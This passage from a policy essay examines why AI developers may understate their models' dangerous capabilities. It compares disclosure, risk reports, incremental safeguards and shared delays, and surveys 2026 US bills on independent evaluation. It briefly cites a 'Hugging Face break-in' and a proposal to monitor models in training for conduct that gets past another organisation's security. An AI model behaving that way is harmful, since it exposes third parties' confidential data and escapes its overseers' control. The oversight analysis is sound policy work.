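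The main problem in Gujarat was that plants chose and paid their auditors. An audit card would have disclosed this but wouldn't have fixed it. Disclosure can also backfire. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) describes an experiment in which advisers helped other people guess the value of coins in a jar. Advisers who earned more when the guesses were too high exaggerated more if they had to disclose this incentive, and the people they advised didn't discount the advice enough.

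### Risk reports or safety cases

Researchers also disagree about what kind of document a developer should write. Redwood Research worries that writing a safety case will distort researchers' thinking, because they start from the position they are supposed to be testing. It prefers a risk report, in which researchers set out how dangerous the system is and why.

One reader objected on Redwood's blog that calling the document a risk report instead of a safety case would make little difference, because any reason researchers have to leave extreme dangers out of one would also apply to the other.

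Buyers' and sellers' advisers showed bias in their private estimates, which gives Redwood some support. People whose job is to argue that a model is safe may well come to believe it too easily. But the reader is right that a new format does not remove the financial stake. Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026 still relied on a staff survey whose wording and follow-ups favoured a reassuring answer.

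The format would probably help more if one team wrote the case for safety, a different team wrote the case against it, and someone with no stake in the launch judged between them. That would take more staff time, and both teams would still work for the same company.

### Smaller steps after a concession

A developer would have less reason to deny that a model is capable of serious harm if the first consequences of conceding it were mild. In the earlier invented example, full safeguards cost $200 million and a wrong denial cost $2 billion, so conceding made financial sense only if the probability that the model was capable of serious harm was above 10%. Suppose the company could instead spend $10 million on a basic filter that prevented half of the loss. The filter would be worth buying at any probability above 1%.

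Allowing smaller steps could also make things worse. At a probability of 12%, full safeguards would cost the company $200 million and save it an expected $240 million, a net gain of $40 million. The basic filter would cost $10 million and save an expected $120 million, a net gain of $110 million. A company that would otherwise have installed full safeguards would therefore install only the filter. To prevent this, smaller steps need a rule for when the company must take the next one.

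OpenAI's partial protections for o3 show that smaller steps are practical. But OpenAI dropped its "low" and "medium" levels in April 2025, so outsiders can't see a model move up gradually.

### Delays that rivals share

A company loses less by delaying if its competitors wait too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published in September, Amodei (2026) called for slower development and blamed commercial incentives for a "race to the bottom" that makes AI's risks more acute. He wanted democratic governments and companies to manage the pace together and the United States to coordinate with China on safety.

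On 30 November, Anthropic adopted a 14-day waiting period before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one. It also postponed the start of training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

Unlike with a threshold, a company can't avoid a wait that applies to every new frontier model by saying that its model couldn't automate AI research. It might still argue that a model is a minor update rather than a new one. The wait is only 14 days, so the company may lose little by it.

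Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry regulate itself and points out that Amodei's company, Anthropic, was winning the race he wanted to slow. A shared delay would suit a company that is ahead. In the earlier example, company A keeps its four-week lead if both companies wait. But the delay also removes A's reason to hide a danger, so the plan could be good for both Anthropic and the public.

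Voluntary coordination fails if one serious competitor refuses. A Google DeepMind employee quoted by The Next Web thought that only the leading companies were in a position to slow down, and doubted that xAI ever would. Rivals that agree to delay products may also breach competition law. A legal requirement would solve both problems within one country, but foreign developers could carry on.

### Where policy stands in December 2026

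*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the think tank Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends the approach California took in SB 53, in which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while the government gains the power to check their claims. The report argues that AI changes too quickly for lawmakers to set detailed rules now, and that disclosure will produce the evidence for better rules later. It also calls on California to strengthen outside evaluation and prepare for AI that automates AI research.

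Their case depends on how much checking happens, and so far California has mostly trusted developers. Independent experts are also hard to find. By the time the report came out, one author had moved to Anthropic and one adviser to OpenAI.

In August, OpenAI asked for SB 53 to be strengthened so that developers would have to monitor models in training for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. This requirement would have covered the Hugging Face break-in. It would also produce evidence that might make it harder for a developer to declare a model incapable of serious harm, but the developer would still set the threshold and decide whether the model met it. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, separately called for a national law with mandatory safety standards and a way to pause development.

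Members of Congress have put forward three major proposals, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and give the government power to block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). The proposals differ in how much they leave to the developer.

| Proposal | Who sets the standard | Who tests or checks | Who can overrule a "no" |
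|---|---|---|---|
| *Trust but Verify* | Developer | Developer; government verifies its claims | No power to approve releases |
| OpenAI's request on SB 53 | Developer | Developer, including during training | No new power |
| Anthropic's October draft bill | Not reported | Registered evaluators, whom developers may pay | Government, for an imminent catastrophic risk |
| FRONTIER Act | Developer; no binding federal safety standards | Independent verification organisations | Government |
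| MONITOR Act | Government, through its approval process | Independent verification organisations | Government, which must approve each release |
| SAFE AI Act | Government | Government evaluators inside the company | Commerce secretary |

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act leaves developers the most discretion. Under the version introduced in July, which has since been revised, licensed verifiers would judge whether the largest developers' frameworks were adequate, and auditors would certify that companies followed them. Developers would still write their own thresholds, though a verifier could object to a vague one. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), so a month-long violation could cost about thirty times SB 53's maximum fine.

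The July bill also ordered Congress's audit office to report each year on whether the auditors remained independent of the industry, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. An annual report might reveal a problem like Gujarat's, but only after the problem had affected a year of determinations. A June forerunner of the bill required each large developer to retain a licensed verifier, according to Cybersecurity Dive. If the final law lets developers choose their verifiers from a list, it will reproduce the part of the old Gujarat system that Duflo and colleagues replaced.

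Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. It would take the final decision away from the developer by barring the sale of advanced models without approval. It would still rely on private verifiers, and their independence would matter even more than under the FRONTIER Act because a biased report could lead the government to endorse a wrong conclusion.

The SAFE AI Act would take the most control away from developers. Its sponsors, two Democrats and one Republican, released a discussion draft on 2 December. Government evaluators would test models before developers used them internally or released them, and the models would have to meet government standards. The government could also limit how fast capabilities grow and require human oversight of AI research. These limits could apply even if a developer claimed that its model can't yet replace researchers, so that claim would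 matter less.

The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Liability makes a wrong denial more expensive, whereas smaller steps and shared delays reduce what a developer loses by conceding. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that liability isn't enough on its own because developers' incentives don't match the public's. In the earlier invented example, a company's interests would match the public's only if it expected to pay $100 billion for a wrong denial, and few companies could pay that much.

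The main weakness of the SAFE AI Act is that most of its measures would take 18 months to start. The Commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but developers would make several more rounds of determinations under their own rules before the other measures began.

Amodei's November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), lists five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and a managed pace for the whole frontier. Together they would require more of developers than Anthropic's October draft. That draft would also have overridden some state laws, whereas Amodei now wants federal law to be mainly a minimum that states can exceed. He opposes letting companies escape liability by complying with the new rules.

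The principles are still an outline, and it will be unclear how independent evaluators would be until a bill specifies who chooses them, who pays them and who can end their access. Developers may have to settle part of this sooner, because the White House's SI Force has given them until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. The plants in Gujarat also hired their own auditors before the trial.
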